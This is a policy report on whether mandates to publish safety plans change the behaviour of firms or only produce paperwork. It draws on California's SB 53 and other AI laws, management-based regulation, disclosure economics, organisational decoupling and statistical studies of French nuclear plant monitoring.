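# Disclosure mandates for safety plans: do they change behaviour or only produce paperwork?

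## What disclosure mandates require and what counts as a change in behaviour

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish specified information. The mandates in this report oblige organisations that run reactors, sell risky drugs, fly passengers or train powerful AI models to tell others how they control the risks of their work, or what happened when the controls failed. Mary Graham traces the idea, in Brookings' *The Power of Publicity* (2002), to a series of articles from 1913 in which the American lawyer Louis Brandeis proposed that businesses reveal basic financial information. Congress wrote that proposal into securities law in 1933 and 1934. Disclosure laws aimed at physical risks came much later. From the mid-1980s American legislatures passed scores of them, covering toxic releases, drinking water and medical errors among other things.

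Several American states have chosen publication as their first rule for advanced AI, which makes it urgent to know whether such duties make dangerous work safer or only produce documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's similar law will apply from 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, and the governor of Illinois signed a third in July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The federal government has opposed such state rules, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks.

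Supporters give different reasons for starting with publication. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy, since acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. A California State Assembly committee analysis went further and described transparency as "the means of ensuring safety". These are separate claims, since a law could produce a lot of useful evidence without reducing the danger.

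### Four ways in which disclosure duties differ

Plan disclosure means publishing what an organisation intends to do, while outcome disclosure means publishing what happened, such as accidents, violations or test results. Outsiders can sometimes check a reported outcome against other evidence, such as a death certificate or a water sample. It is harder for them to check whether an organisation follows its plan, because they mostly can't see the conduct the plan describes.

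Disclosure duties also differ in who receives the information. Brandeis thought it useless merely to file a statement with the government, and wanted the facts put in front of the buyer in large type. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes developers post certain facts about each model on their websites, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires similar disclosures to regulators. A single statute can treat different documents differently. SB 53 makes the framework public but exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Governments can also withdraw public access, as American officials did after the attacks of September 2001, when they removed reports about risks at nuclear power plants from government websites.

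Some laws require a plan without requiring anyone to follow it. The Massachusetts Toxic Use Reduction Act, one of three case studies in *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less. Firms do not have to carry out these plans, and the public cannot read them because the law treats them as proprietary. California, by contrast, requires a large AI developer to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" its framework, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Breaking a commitment in the framework is then a violation, which also gives developers a reason to commit to less.

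The remaining difference is that Illinois requires annual independent audits of large AI developers and California does not. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) centres its account of the bill on these audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. SB 1047, the broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required audits (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

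A "checked" plan may have received very little scrutiny, however. American food safety rules require processors to identify hazards in production, find the points where they can remove those hazards or reduce them to an acceptable level, set a limit for each point and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could visit fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line on each visit. In about half of those visits the line was not running, so the inspector could review only paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good, which they lacked the expertise to assess. Officials in its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Private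 auditors have some incentive to be lenient because the firm they audit often chooses and pays them.

One example from each of the main fields shows how the distinctions combine:

- **Nuclear power:** French operators must declare significant safety events to the national regulator, which publishes notices of the more serious ones and inspects the plants, so this is outcome disclosure, partly public, with an outside check.
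- **Drugs:** The FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a medicine with serious risks, a public plan which the agency approves and the manufacturer must carry out and assess.
- **Aviation:** American airlines must disclose serious safety incidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board then investigates; this is outcome disclosure with a strong outside check.
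- **AI:** SB 53 requires a public plan and compliance with it, but no independent audit.

The nuclear and aviation examples concern the disclosure of events rather than plans, so they provide no evidence on whether companies follow the plans they publish. Even if publishing incidents improved conduct at reactors, it would not follow that publishing intentions improves conduct at AI companies.

### Management-based regulation and box-ticking

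Most of the plan duties above are management-based regulation, which requires firms to write and, usually, follow their own risk plans but leaves the specific measures to them. Coglianese and Lazer distinguished three types of regulation by the stage at which a government intervenes in a firm's work. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage. Technology-based regulation intervenes later by prescribing equipment or steps, and performance-based regulation does so by setting a result that the firm must reach. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) uses a slightly different scheme. It describes management-based rules as "macro-means" regulation, because they address the overall risk of an operation but prescribe a means, the management system, rather than a result. It adds that regulators often mislabel these rules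 "performance-based". The label is misleading because a pipeline company can comply with a duty to manage risk and still have a pipeline burst.

Disclosure and management-based regulation overlap but are not the same. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as the goal itself when lawmakers want only to inform the public, and as an elementary form of management-based regulation when lawmakers want managers to notice and care about a risk. SB 53 has elements of both because it requires a developer to have a plan and publish it.

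Coglianese and Lazer thought the case for management-based rules was strongest where regulated firms differ greatly or change quickly, and where the government cannot readily measure the results it cares about. Frontier AI seems to fit that description. But if a regulator cannot measure danger well enough to set a target for it, researchers will probably struggle to measure whether safety plans reduced it.

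The standard worry about these rules is box-ticking, where a firm meets the letter of a documentation duty but does not change the work it describes. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms may treat planning as a "paper exercise" to avoid costly measures. A company can do this without lying if it files an accurate description of what it already does on time and changes nothing. Plan duties can also encourage concealment, which is a separate problem. A processor gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never have found, particularly one that is expensive to fix. The main reason for letting a firm write its own plan is its private knowledge, which also allows it to leave things out.

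Critics have made a similar complaint about detailed technical rules. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, investigators faulted American offshore regulation for encouraging a "compliance mind-set" in which operators worked through a checklist of narrow requirements. In response, the government also required operators to run a comprehensive safety management system. So box-ticking under a plan duty does not by itself show that prescriptive rules would have worked better.

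### More documents, more honest reporting, less danger

Three different results can follow from a disclosure mandate, and discussions of whether one "works" often run them together.

The easiest effect to observe is more documents, such as frameworks on websites, entries in registries and reports in a regulator's files. A mandate does not guarantee even this. Three years after the food safety rules began to apply to fish processors, most still had plans that did not comply.

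More honest reporting means that the documents match events and practice more closely than before, which is valuable in itself. If the purpose of SB 53 is to generate evidence, as Ziosi and colleagues hold, the law would achieve something by leading developers to report failures candidly, even if the failures continued.

Less danger means that harmful events become rarer, less severe or less likely. This is the result that the California committee analysis referred to, and it is the hardest to establish.

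An organisation changes its behaviour when it does something in its hazardous work, beyond producing documents, that it would not have done without the mandate, such as running an extra test, replacing a valve, hiring a safety engineer or delaying a release. A developer that already wrote and followed a safety plan may change nothing when the law begins to require one, so its full compliance does not show that the law had an effect. A change in behaviour does not guarantee safety either, because the extra test may be a poor one.

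Coglianese and Lazer cited a survey in which about 80% of facilities under the Massachusetts toxics law reported carrying out at least some of the reduction projects they had identified in planning. This is encouraging because the law did not require them to carry out any. But the figure relies on facilities' own reports, counts a facility with one small project as a success, and does not show how many of the projects would have gone ahead without the law.

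### Why a rise in reported incidents can be good news

Many disclosure systems depend on self-reporting, a duty on operators to tell the regulator about their own failures. The number of reports then depends on two quantities:

reported incidents = true incidents × share reported

Suppose 100 incidents occur in a year and operators report half of them, so the regulator receives 50 reports. The next year, after a new law takes effect, 90 incidents occur and operators report 70% of them, so the regulator receives 63 reports. Actual incidents have fallen by 10%, but reported incidents have risen by 26%, and anyone who compared only the report totals would conclude that the law had failed.

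Reports can also fall while incidents rise. If incidents rise from 100 to 110 and the share reported falls from 50% to 40%, reports drop from 50 to 44, and the industry looks safer when it is more dangerous. The regulator cannot work out the number of incidents from the number of reports alone. The 63 reports in the first example could come from 90 incidents at 70% reporting or 126 incidents at 50%. With reporting up from 50% to 70%, as in that example, incidents would have to fall below about 71 before the number of reports fell at all.

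This would matter less if the share reported stayed roughly constant, but a disclosure mandate is likely to change it, in a direction that is hard to predict. Penalties for not reporting and more frequent inspections should raise the share, while publicity may lower it if managers fear for the firm's reputation. The policy therefore changes the reporting that is used to measure its effect.

Researchers have tried several ways around the problem, and each leaves something unresolved.

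| Kind of study | How it tries to get round the problem | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical studies of nuclear plants, including one from France | Compare events that operators can hardly hide, such as automatic reactor shutdowns, with events that someone must choose to declare | Whether the events that nobody can hide track the worst dangers |
| Natural experiments, which use a change the researcher did not control, such as a new law | Compare organisations that the law reached with similar ones that it did not, ideally on outcomes that a third party records | Whether the law changed reporting as well, where the outcome is self-reported |
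| Registry audits | Start from a list of drug trials that should appear and count those that do | Whether the entries are accurate, and whether anyone acts on them |
| Programme evaluations | Use prescriptions, medical records or surveys of doctors and patients | What would have happened without the programme |
| Comparisons of institutions | Treat willingness to report as the thing to explain, and set public schemes against confidential ones | Which of the many differences between institutions matters |
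| Accident inquiries | Begin with a harm that certainly occurred and trace it back through the safety documents | How often similar documents existed where no accident followed |
| Fieldwork | Watch the work and compare it with the paperwork | Whether a few sites represent the rest |

Theory can identify the conditions under which a mandate should reduce danger, and so which of these measurements would be worth having, but it cannot show that a mandate has reduced danger.

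### Rare catastrophes and substitute measures

Even perfect incident reporting would not be enough to show whether the risk of the most serious harms has changed. SB 53 concerns events on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and regulation in the most comparable industries is also aimed mainly at disasters that almost never happen. The Transportation Research Board committee concluded that changes in the risk of such events seldom show up in incident data.

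Suppose an industry has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. Its chance of going 20 years without one is about 82%. If a new law halves the annual risk to 0.5%, that chance rises to about 90%. Twenty quiet years would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the law worked, even though it halved the risk. The committee warned that a regulator can mistake a long quiet period for proof that its rules are effective, and that a single disaster can discredit rules that were reducing risk. Weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, President Obama had said that technological advances had made offshore drilling significantly safer.

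Researchers therefore use substitute measures such as near misses, rule violations, equipment failures and the quality of the plans themselves. The committee recommended that regulators and industry track near misses and other precursors, but cautioned that these may not correlate closely enough with major accidents to support enforceable targets. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work the committee drew on, offered part of the explanation. He argued that small failures occur constantly in complex systems and that catastrophe comes when several combine in an unexpected way, so a plant could considerably reduce its minor failures without preventing the combination that would destroy it.

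The reporting problem is also worse for near misses, because a near miss usually enters the record only if someone who was there decides to report it, whereas an explosion enters the record whether or not the operator wants it to.

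## How publishing a safety plan could change conduct, and how it could fail to

A duty to publish a safety plan directly produces only a document. It changes a firm's conduct only if customers, investors, judges, regulators, competitors, the firm's own staff or others act on that document. In an essay for Brookings, Graham contrasts this with ordinary regulation, in which lawmakers decide how much risk is acceptable when they set a safety standard. If they require disclosure instead, they leave the acceptable level of risk to be settled by pressure from these groups.

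### How readers' reactions reach the firm

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studies eighteen disclosure policies and describes how they work as an "action cycle". The firm publishes information. The people lawmakers hoped to inform take it into account and change what they do, for example by buying from another firm. The firm then has to notice the change, understand what caused it and respond. In this account, a policy has effects once people change their behaviour, but it is effective only if the firm's response substantially advances the policy's purpose.

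Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County seem to have changed both where customers ate and how restaurants handled hygiene. Under a 1997 rule, restaurants must display an A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) cites research showing that restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

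State laws on publishing hospital errors had achieved much less when Fung and colleagues reviewed them. Investigators struggled to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome. Patients often had little choice of hospital and relied on their doctors' advice. Few people were present when an error occurred, so honest reporting was very hard to enforce.

A safety plan is more like the hospital reports than the restaurant grades. It is long and technical, no inspector has given it a letter grade, and readers cannot see the work it describes. The number of steps between disclosure and a change in conduct also makes failure more likely. Suppose the information must reach users and change their choices, and the firm must then notice and respond usefully. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would succeed only about 41% of the time.

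A firm may not change its conduct even when readers care about what it discloses. Fung and colleagues rated eight policies in detail and judged that only two, corporate financial reporting and restaurant grades, had become a regular part of firms' decisions. In both cases, readers' reactions quickly affect the share price or revenue, which managers watch closely. They thought a polluting company was unlikely to respond to neighbours who moved away, because their departure cost it nothing. Safety plans for reactors and AI models face the same difficulty, since many of the people at risk buy nothing from the firm and so cannot take their business elsewhere. Investors can put pressure on the firm, but they have reason to do so only over losses that the firm itself would bear.

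Managers who worry about their firm's reputation sometimes improve its conduct before anyone complains, so a mandate could work even if hardly anyone read the documents. *Eighteen Major Cases*, the appendix to *Full Disclosure*, describes what happened after Congress made manufacturers publish their releases of toxic chemicals. Some large companies made immediate and drastic cuts, and observers credited the requirement with reducing releases by nearly half in little more than a decade.

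Some of that fall in reported releases may not have been real. Companies estimated their own releases and could change the method without notice, and Fung and colleagues cite research suggesting that some did so to report lower figures. The scheme also measured releases in pounds, which journalists misread as a ranking of danger, and this encouraged firms to cut the weight of their releases rather than the toxicity. A safety plan gives readers even less to compare, because it describes what a company intends to do instead of reporting figures on what has happened.

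### Courts, regulators, rivals and staff

A court can hold a firm to its published promises even if no customer has read them. In American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can already treat a broken promise in a privacy policy as a deceptive practice. SB 53 goes further, because a developer violates the law simply by departing from its framework. How much this achieves depends on how the framework is worded. If a developer promises to run a named test before every release and doesn't, the breach is clear, but it is hard to prove that a developer has broken a promise to "take appropriate measures".

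Publication can also protect a firm in court. American judges may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term if, among other things, the seller hid it from the buyer. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) points out that an empty but formally correct disclosure can defeat that objection, however bad the term. In a 2006 case against the phone company Cingular, a court rejected such a claim because the customer had unlimited time to read the clause. After an accident, a developer could similarly argue that it had disclosed how it managed the risk and had then followed its plan.

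Regulators can compare firms' plans and ask the firm with the weakest one why it omits a test that the others run. They have most influence when the firm needs their permission. American banks must publish data on their mortgage lending, and *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) notes that regulators can consider those data when a bank seeks a merger. Executives become very sensitive to the lending figures during an attempted merger and give them little attention at other times. SB 53 does not require state approval of the framework before a release, so Californian officials lack this leverage.

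Rivals also read these plans, and their response is less predictable. A developer might copy a competitor's better test, or drop one of its own after learning that the competitor does less. Employees are best placed to compare the plan with daily practice. SB 53 legally protects some of them if they report a violation, which may deter a firm from publishing a plan that its engineers know is false.

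### Writing the plan as self-examination

Writing a plan could change conduct even if nobody read the finished document. Someone has to list the hazards and find out who is responsible for each, and may discover that nobody is responsible for some of them. Fung and colleagues report that when legislation forced chief executives to sign their companies' toxic pollution reports, some told researchers that they had focused on total pollution for the first time. Managers who already wanted safer practices could also cite the new duty in arguments with colleagues.

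Self-examination can change a firm's conduct without any public involvement. The Massachusetts toxics law relied almost entirely on this route, and most facilities reported acting on their plans even though outsiders could not read them. If self-examination explains most of the benefit of safety plans, lawmakers could get that benefit by requiring firms to write confidential plans. The effect is likely to be largest at firms that have never written a plan before.

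### Why silence might give a bad firm away

A well-known result in economics implies that governments should not need to mandate disclosure. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) each showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will voluntarily reveal the quality of their products. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. A sensible buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this "unravelling".

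Suppose five firms sell the same product with different levels of safety, and informed buyers would pay them 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If all five stay silent, buyers cannot tell them apart and offer each the average, 50. The firms worth 90 and 70 gain by proving their safety, so they disclose. Buyers now know that any silent firm is worth 50, 30 or 10, and cut their offer to 30. The firm worth 50 therefore discloses, the offer falls to 20, and the firm worth 30 discloses too. Buyers can then infer that the one firm still silent is worth 10.

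The result fails easily, for example when disclosure is expensive. If disclosure costs 15, the firm worth 30 would spend 15 to raise its price from 20 to 30, so it stays silent, as does the firm worth 10, and buyers pay 20 for both. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, including that disclosure is free, that quality has a single well-defined dimension, that sellers know their own quality, and that buyers will pay for any improvement and draw the right conclusion from silence. It also notes that restaurants have not usually published their hygiene reports until the law required it.

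Several of these assumptions fail badly for safety plans. Buyers of AI services or nuclear electricity may care little about a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. If so, a firm can't charge more by proving that it is safer. Safety also has many dimensions, so a plan can be strong on security and weak on testing.

A firm may not know how dangerous its own technology is, either. *Certification Design with Common Values* explains that bad sellers can hide among uninformed ones, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose the example also includes five firms that have never tested their products and are worth 50 on average. If the firms worth 30 and 10 also keep quiet, the seven silent firms are worth about 41 on average, and buyers offer each of them that much. The firm worth 10 now sells for about four times its value, because buyers cannot tell whether a silent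 firm found a problem or never tested for one.

The most serious failure is that readers cannot verify a safety plan when it is published, because it describes conduct that has not happened yet. Milgrom's salesman, by contrast, could not lie because a demonstration, or a law against false advertising, would expose him. Readers also have no list of what the plan should contain, so they may not realise that something is missing.

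These failures weaken the claim that the market makes a mandate unnecessary, but a mandate repairs only some of them. It stops firms from staying silent, but it does not make their promises checkable or give buyers a reason to care about harm to strangers. It may also reduce what firms know. Dranove and Jin report theoretical work showing that when information is costly to acquire, a duty to disclose it can lead sellers to collect less. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results. A duty to publish test results alongside a safety plan gives an AI developer a similar reason to run fewer tests, unless the law also requires specific tests.

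### Disclosures that nobody uses

Ben-Shahar and Schneider made the broadest attack on mandated disclosure. They surveyed research on loan terms, medical consent, contract small print and police warnings, among other things, and concluded that such mandates regularly fail to inform people or improve their decisions. For a mandate to succeed, lawmakers must choose the right information, firms must assemble and present it properly, and recipients must read it, understand it and use it well. They thought all three rarely happened together. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting medical information but only 33 on wanting to make the decision themselves. Ben-Shahar later summarised their book in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

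Most of this evidence concerns ordinary people who receive standard information before making an unfamiliar decision. Few members of the public will read a reactor operator's or an AI developer's safety plan, but it may still be useful if experts do. Investors in public companies have long relied on brokers, analysts and fund managers to interpret financial reports.

Chemical safety sheets are a closer parallel. American employers must give workers data sheets on hazardous substances, and surveys found that workers understood only about 60% of the information, according to *Eighteen Major Cases*. Yet in a 1992 government survey, 30% of employers said they had switched to less hazardous chemicals because of the information they received. These were self-reports, but if they were roughly accurate, the sheets changed conduct mainly through professional buyers rather than through the workers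 the law was meant to inform.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipated this reply and doubted that expert readers protect everyone else. They objected, among other things, that firms can identify the few careful readers and give only them better terms. This is a real problem with contracts, where a customer who reads the small print can opt out of a clause. It is much less of a problem with catastrophic risk, because a reactor's safety measures protect the neighbours whether or not they have read the plan.

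Their other objections are harder to dismiss. They noted that consumer watchdogs often rely on their own tests and on users' reports rather than on mandated documents. An expert who reads that a developer tests for dangerous capabilities still does not know whether the tests are any good. Experts may also have conflicts of interest. After the energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001, ten large investment firms settled charges that they had let their banking business improperly influence their research analysts, who were supposed to be among the most skilled readers of company accounts. AI evaluators who rely on developers for access or contracts could face similar pressure.

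Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argued that legislators who have passed a disclosure mandate tend to regard the job as done and put off harder measures. Some supporters of SB 53 expect the opposite, because they think its disclosures will provide evidence for later policy. Both could happen in different legislatures, and finding out which is more common would require comparing what lawmakers did after passing such mandates.

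### Procedures in place of safety

A plan can mislead even an attentive reader if it describes practices the organisation does not follow. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why this happens so often. Organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders see them as signs of competence, which brings funding, approval and legal protection. These structures may suit the work badly. An organisation would then work less well if it followed them strictly, but would lose support if it openly rejected them. So it keeps the formal structures and does the work differently, a lasting gap that sociologists call decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting the work closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

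A safety plan can fail to change conduct without anyone being dishonest. A safety department may write a careful plan to satisfy a regulator while engineers, who have deadlines and their own ways of judging risk, carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that the gap between plan and practice should be widest where outsiders value the document highly and cannot easily measure results. Both conditions hold for catastrophic risk.

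The gap between paperwork and practice may not last. A firm that creates a safety office to satisfy outsiders also hires people whose careers depend on that office mattering, and they may gradually get the firm to follow its procedures. Publishing the plan could help them, because breaking a public commitment is more embarrassing than ignoring an internal memo. Meyer and Rowan's theory does not establish how often this happens, so researchers have gone to workplaces to compare written procedures with what people actually do.

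The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how decoupled procedures can survive legal scrutiny. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but left unclear what they had to do to comply. Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) described how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written rules that signalled compliance. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, examined federal court rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Judges deferred most when they had to rule on something they could not observe directly, and an organisation's control over a disaster that has not happened is similarly hard to observe.

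A court applying SB 53 would have to examine what the developer did as well as what it wrote, which should help with clear breaches. But in one respect it would have less to work with than the judges Edelman studied. The Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination itself, so a judge could in principle find that an employer with excellent procedures had still discriminated. A law that requires only that a developer write a plan and follow it gives a judge no separate safety standard for finding the plan inadequate.

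In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power gave reasons to doubt the usual remedy, independent audits. Auditors of large organisations rarely have the time or knowledge to examine the work directly. Instead, they check the organisation's own systems of control, looking at whether a procedure exists, whether someone signed the form and whether the records agree. Organisations learn to produce the records that auditors look for, so an audit can be very reassuring while revealing little about safety.

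Power's criticism applies more to some audits than to others. An auditor who only checks records will at least catch a firm that never ran a promised test, unless the firm forged the records. An auditor who reruns a sample of tests learns much more, at higher cost. The audits that Illinois requires of AI developers could therefore be valuable or nearly worthless, depending on whether auditors get access to the models and have the skill to test them. Power also recognised that staff sometimes begin to organise their work around what auditors measure. This changes behaviour, but it could make the work less safe if the auditors measure the wrong things.

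### The incentive to promise little

When a firm writes its own safety plan and the state fines it only for breaking that plan, the firm chooses both whether to promise a safety measure and whether to carry it out.

Suppose that a safety test costs $2 million, and that promising it earns the firm goodwill from customers and officials worth $1.5 million. If the firm promises the test and skips it, it risks a fine. The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects the breach. The firm compares three options:

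- promise the test and run it: $1.5 million − $2 million = a loss of $0.5 million
- promise the test and skip it: $1.5 million − the expected fine
- leave the test out of the plan: zero

The table shows which option leaves the firm best off as the rules change.

| Fine | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Must the plan include the test? | Best option for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $0.1 million | No | Promise it and skip it |
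| $10 million | 10% | $1 million | No | Promise it and skip it |
| $10 million | 30% | $3 million | No | Leave it out |
| $1 million | 10% | $0.1 million | Yes | Promise it and skip it |
| $10 million | 30% | $3 million | Yes | Promise it and run it |

The firm runs the test in only one of the five cases, the one that combines tougher enforcement with a minimum content rule. Tougher enforcement alone stops the firm from lying, but the firm responds by shortening the plan, and the world is no safer. A minimum content rule alone produces a fuller plan that the firm ignores. SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million per violation, so the firm would skip a $2 million test even if it were certain to be caught.

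The firm in this example is more calculating than most real ones. A company caught breaking a safety promise would probably lose more in reputation than it paid in fines, which has the same effect as raising the fine. Many engineers and executives also want to run safety tests for their own sake. And if readers valued the promise at $3 million instead of $1.5 million, then under the stricter enforcement the firm would promise the test and run it even without a content rule. More generally, when firms choose the content of their plans, a fine leads this firm to run a test only if the test costs less than both the expected fine and the goodwill the promise earns. Enforcement can help even honest firms, because readers have more reason to value a promise that would bring a fine if broken.

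A minimum content rule is also harder to write than it looks in the table. If the law requires only that a plan cover testing, a firm can promise a token $50,000 test, run it and comply in full. To prevent this, a regulator has to specify which tests are good enough, but legislators choose management-based regulation largely because regulators don't know that. One compromise is to let firms write their plans and give the regulator power to reject weak ones, as the FDA can with a drug company's risk plan. The law also has to limit later revisions, or a firm can remove a promise once it becomes expensive. Some AI developers have already loosened commitments in their frameworks.

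### Predictions that the evidence can test

These accounts lead to different expectations about what researchers should find.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Readers put pressure on firms | Conduct improves most where customers or investors can compare firms and go elsewhere, and little where they cannot |
| Writing the plan forces self-examination | Confidential plans work about as well as public ones, and most of the gain comes early, at firms that had no plan before |
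| Courts and regulators hold firms to their words | Conduct improves after inspections and fines, mainly where plans contain precise promises |
| Firms have an incentive to promise little | Plans become vaguer when penalties rise, unless the law fixes their content |
| Nobody uses the documents | Missing or false entries remain uncorrected for years |
| Firms decouple plans from work | The quality of a site's documents says little about its practices or its accident rate |
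| Officials and auditors accept procedures as proof | Firms pass inspections and audits shortly before accidents that reveal long-standing failures |

Some findings would fit more than one row. If a plan becomes shorter after a law takes effect, the firm may have dropped a safety measure or stopped claiming one it never carried out. Researchers cannot tell which from the plan alone, so they need a record of the tests the firm ran before and after the change. Similarly, a fall in accidents after a publication law may be due to inspections that began at the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers need cases where publication changed but inspection did not, or where inspectors visited some sites more often than others under the same publication rules.

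## Statistical studies of publicity and inspection at nuclear plants

One national regulator inspects all French nuclear plants, but local residents scrutinise some plants much more than others, which makes France close to a case where publicity varies and inspection does not. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, used these differences to test whether scrutiny makes reactors safer or only makes managers more honest about incidents. They found more honest reporting and no clear gain in safety. American studies help with the opposite case, because reactors there have the same federal regulator but differ in who inspects them and how they earn money.

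### Local commissions in France

A 2006 law on nuclear transparency gave everyone in France a right to information about the risks of nuclear activities. Operators must tell anyone who asks what they know about those risks and what they do to reduce them, according to ASN (2024), the national nuclear safety authority. The law also required a local information commission for every nuclear site, although most areas with a site had already set one up voluntarily. Elected officials hold at least half the seats on each commission, and environmental groups, plant unions and qualified residents share the rest.

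Plant managers meet the commission two or three times a year to explain the significant safety events at each reactor. Commission members can question the managers, invite the press, send newsletters to residents and hire independent experts, for example to measure radioactivity in local streams. Members cannot fine a plant or order it to change anything. They need the operator's consent to observe an inspection, as ASN (2021) notes.

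At least some commissions use the information they receive. *The role of the public in the French nuclear sector* (Kerveillant, 2018) describes three years of fieldwork with the commissions of Nord-Cotentin, in north-west France. The operator sends members a summary within days of an incident and later gives a presentation with diagrams and pictures. Members tried to analyse most incidents further, and some reports led them to start their own inquiries.

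### Telling honesty apart from safety

French plant managers must declare certain events to the nuclear regulator, ASN. Most are minor departures from operating rules, and the average reactor declared about 13 events a year. A manager may prefer to keep quiet, because ASN can demand expensive repairs after a declaration. But inspectors can read the plant's records of events that managers judged too minor to declare, and the state can prosecute the firm for hiding a significant one. Publicity gives managers another reason not to hide events. Greenpeace activists invaded the Fessenheim plant in 2014 after the public learned that its managers had understated an incident.

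The number of declared events depends on both how many events occur and what share of them managers declare. Bizet and colleagues therefore looked at automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers cannot miss or conceal because the reactor's electricity output stops at once. If scrutiny makes managers more careful, these shutdowns should become rarer. If declarations rise while shutdowns stay the same, managers are probably declaring a larger share of events.

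As a further check, the economists counted unplanned uses of each reactor's safeguard systems, events that are rare, severe and easy for inspectors to spot. They also measured the electricity each reactor lost to unexpected stops and overrunning maintenance, assuming that a more carefully run plant is also more reliable.

### Budgets as a measure of scrutiny

Bizet and colleagues measured scrutiny by each commission's annual budget. ASN and the departments, which are local governments, fund the commissions. The law sets no amount, so the departments chose sums ranging from 4,000 to 198,000 euros a year. Fourteen commissions supplied usable figures, covering 50 of the country's 58 reactors between 2008 and 2015. These gave 234 observations out of a possible 464, each for one reactor in one year.

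A simple comparison of budgets and declarations would be misleading because the plant's conduct may influence the budget. For example, if local politicians suspected a manager of hiding incidents, they might give the commission more money. Large budgets would then coincide with few declarations, and scrutiny would seem to reduce reporting even if it had no effect.

To avoid this, the economists used an instrument, something that changes the commission's budget for reasons unrelated to the plant. Their instrument was the error each department made in forecasting its own revenue. A department that collects more tax than it expected can spend more on everything, including its commission. Because accounts appear with a delay, the economists matched each error with the commission's budget two years later. If a plant declares more events after such a windfall, the extra scrutiny is a plausible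 cause, because the plant's manager had no part in the forecasting error.

The estimates in the table come from the 2017 draft. They compare each reactor with itself in other years and remove changes common to all reactors in the sample.

| Measure | Average | Change per extra €1,000 of commission budget | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared events, per reactor per year | 12.9 | +0.13 (about 1%) | Only at the lenient 10% level |
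| Automatic shutdowns, per reactor per year | 0.8 | +0.005 (under 1%) | No |
| Unplanned uses of safeguard systems, per reactor per year | 0.2 | −0.028 (about 13%) | Yes |
| Output lost to overrunning maintenance | 4.8% | −0.01 percentage points | No |
| Output lost to unexpected stops | 3.3% | −0.03 percentage points | No |

Bizet and colleagues concluded that scrutiny had improved compliance with the reporting rules but not safety, because declarations rose while shutdowns and reliability did not detectably change. The draft's introduction and conclusion put the cost of 1% more compliance at 2,000 euros, while the table puts it at 1,000 euros, both tiny sums for the nuclear industry. The higher figure matches a simpler calculation that does not compare each reactor with itself.

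The economists later extended their data back to 1978 and added breaches of radiological and environmental standards. In *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (2020; journal version 2022), they again found that local monitoring and information significantly increased compliance but had "little or no direct effect on safety".

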